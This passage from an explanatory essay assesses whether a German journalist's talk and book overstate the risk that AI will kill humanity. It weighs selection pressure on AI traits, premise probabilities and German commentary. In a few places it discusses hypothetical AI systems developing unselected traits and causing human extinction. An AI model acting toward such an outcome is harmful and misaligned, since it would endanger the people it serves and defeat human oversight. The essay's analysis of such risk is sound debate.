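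Domestication describes the present better, since AI systems don't yet decide which of them get copied. But breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Developers, too, select for what they can measure, such as a high test score, and may also get traits they didn't select for. So the evolutionary pressure is real, but it doesn't make human extinction inevitable. In his own sentence, Tuck claims only that there is "no guarantee" of our survival, which hardly anyone would deny.

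### From "could" to "will"

The premises have to be true together, and that is where the flat assertion in the talk's title runs into trouble. As an illustration, with invented numbers, give each of the four an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are. The chance of all four is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or about 41 per cent. Someone who finds every step very likely should still think that the conclusion is more likely false than true. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, one would need to be almost 99 per cent sure of each step, and nobody has evidence of that quality about the motives of a machine that does not exist.

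This kind of arithmetic can also understate the risk. A critic can make any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, and the four premises describe only one route to disaster. If a second, independent route had the same 41 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 65 per cent. Even an improbable danger can be worth preventing. With more than eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent risk of extinction amounts to an expected loss of over 80 million lives. These arguments support the claim that AI could kill us, which is alarming enough, but not the claim that it will.

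### Who has called it alarmism?

Alarmism means presenting a danger as greater, more certain or nearer than the evidence supports. Hardly anyone seems to have accused Tuck of it by name. No AI researcher appears to have published a detailed review of the book or a point-by-point reply to the talk, even though the talk had more than 2.7 million views by July 2019, according to WVXU. Most of what is in print about either is promotion or brief notices, so the case that Tuck is alarmist has to be based on what he and his publisher have said.

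Readers can easily mistake more general German complaints for criticism of Tuck. Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, criticised popular writers on AI in 2015, a year before the book came out. Thilo Stadelmann, a computer scientist in Switzerland, spoke against exaggerated fear in his own TEDx talk in 2025. The script, *How not to fear AI*, compares AI to a DJ, who imitates some parts of making music very well but uses a method that can never cover all of it. He argues that AI cleverly interpolates between recorded samples of human behaviour, so it will not become an "AI overlord" on a level with humanity.

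Stadelmann's argument does not count against Tuck, because an AI can be dangerous without resembling a human mind. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go without thinking about the game as he did. AI has also found new solutions to old mathematical problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only blends recordings.

Tuck's record against this definition is mixed. His own quoted words are less certain than the publicity around them. The WVXU headline says that AI will kill us all, the text beneath it warns that AI "could end up being the death of humanity as we know it", and the quotation from Tuck only denies a guarantee. A careful news editor would have asked for evidence before accepting the headline. On nearness, the blurb's February 2021 forecast for the next "few years" has held up poorly. Nearly six years later, AI is part of many people's daily lives, but people still run the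 power grids and the food supply, and nobody has shown that AI could wipe out humanity.

The best defence of Tuck is that Germany was neglecting the risk and needed a forceful warning. In a 2023 interview with the science-fiction writer Karl von Wendt, Heil recalled that uncontrollable AI had long been a subject only for science fiction, until ChatGPT and similar chatbots brought it into politics and the media. That is true of politics, but German readers could already find the question elsewhere. Bostrom's book had been out in German since 2014. A 2015 discussion paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken*, whose contributors included the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, predicted that algorithms would increasingly optimise themselves, to a superhuman level. In *Computer, klüger als der Mensch?*, published in the magazine *Psychologie Heute* in January 2016, Lenzen (2016) asked whether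 artificial intelligences would one day emancipate themselves from humans and develop on their own. Tuck was early, and probably reached people who read none of these. But although neglect of the risk would justify drawing more attention to it, it doesn't make Tuck's predictions any more certain.

The subject is no longer neglected. In December 2023, journalists at the Science Media Center's press briefing *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* could question academics from Tübingen, Aachen, Darmstadt and Luleå in Sweden about whether AI was on its way to superintelligence. *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation, describes how the subject moved from the academic fringe to the centre of political debate within three years of ChatGPT's release. It contrasts a utopia in which people have everything they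 want with former OpenAI employees' scenarios of human extinction as early as 2030, a more specific timeframe than Tuck's "few years".

The people giving the warning have changed as well. In February 2026 the business daily Handelsblatt (2026) ran an interview with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and has worked on AI for about fifty years. The first edition of his standard AI textbook, published in the 1990s, ended with a chapter on what happens if the field succeeds. He thought then that dangerous systems were very far off and that researchers would find safeguards with real guarantees along the way. He began to doubt this during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014, before Tuck's book appeared. A German reader who dismissed the warning in 2016 because it came from a television journalist can no longer dismiss it for that reason.
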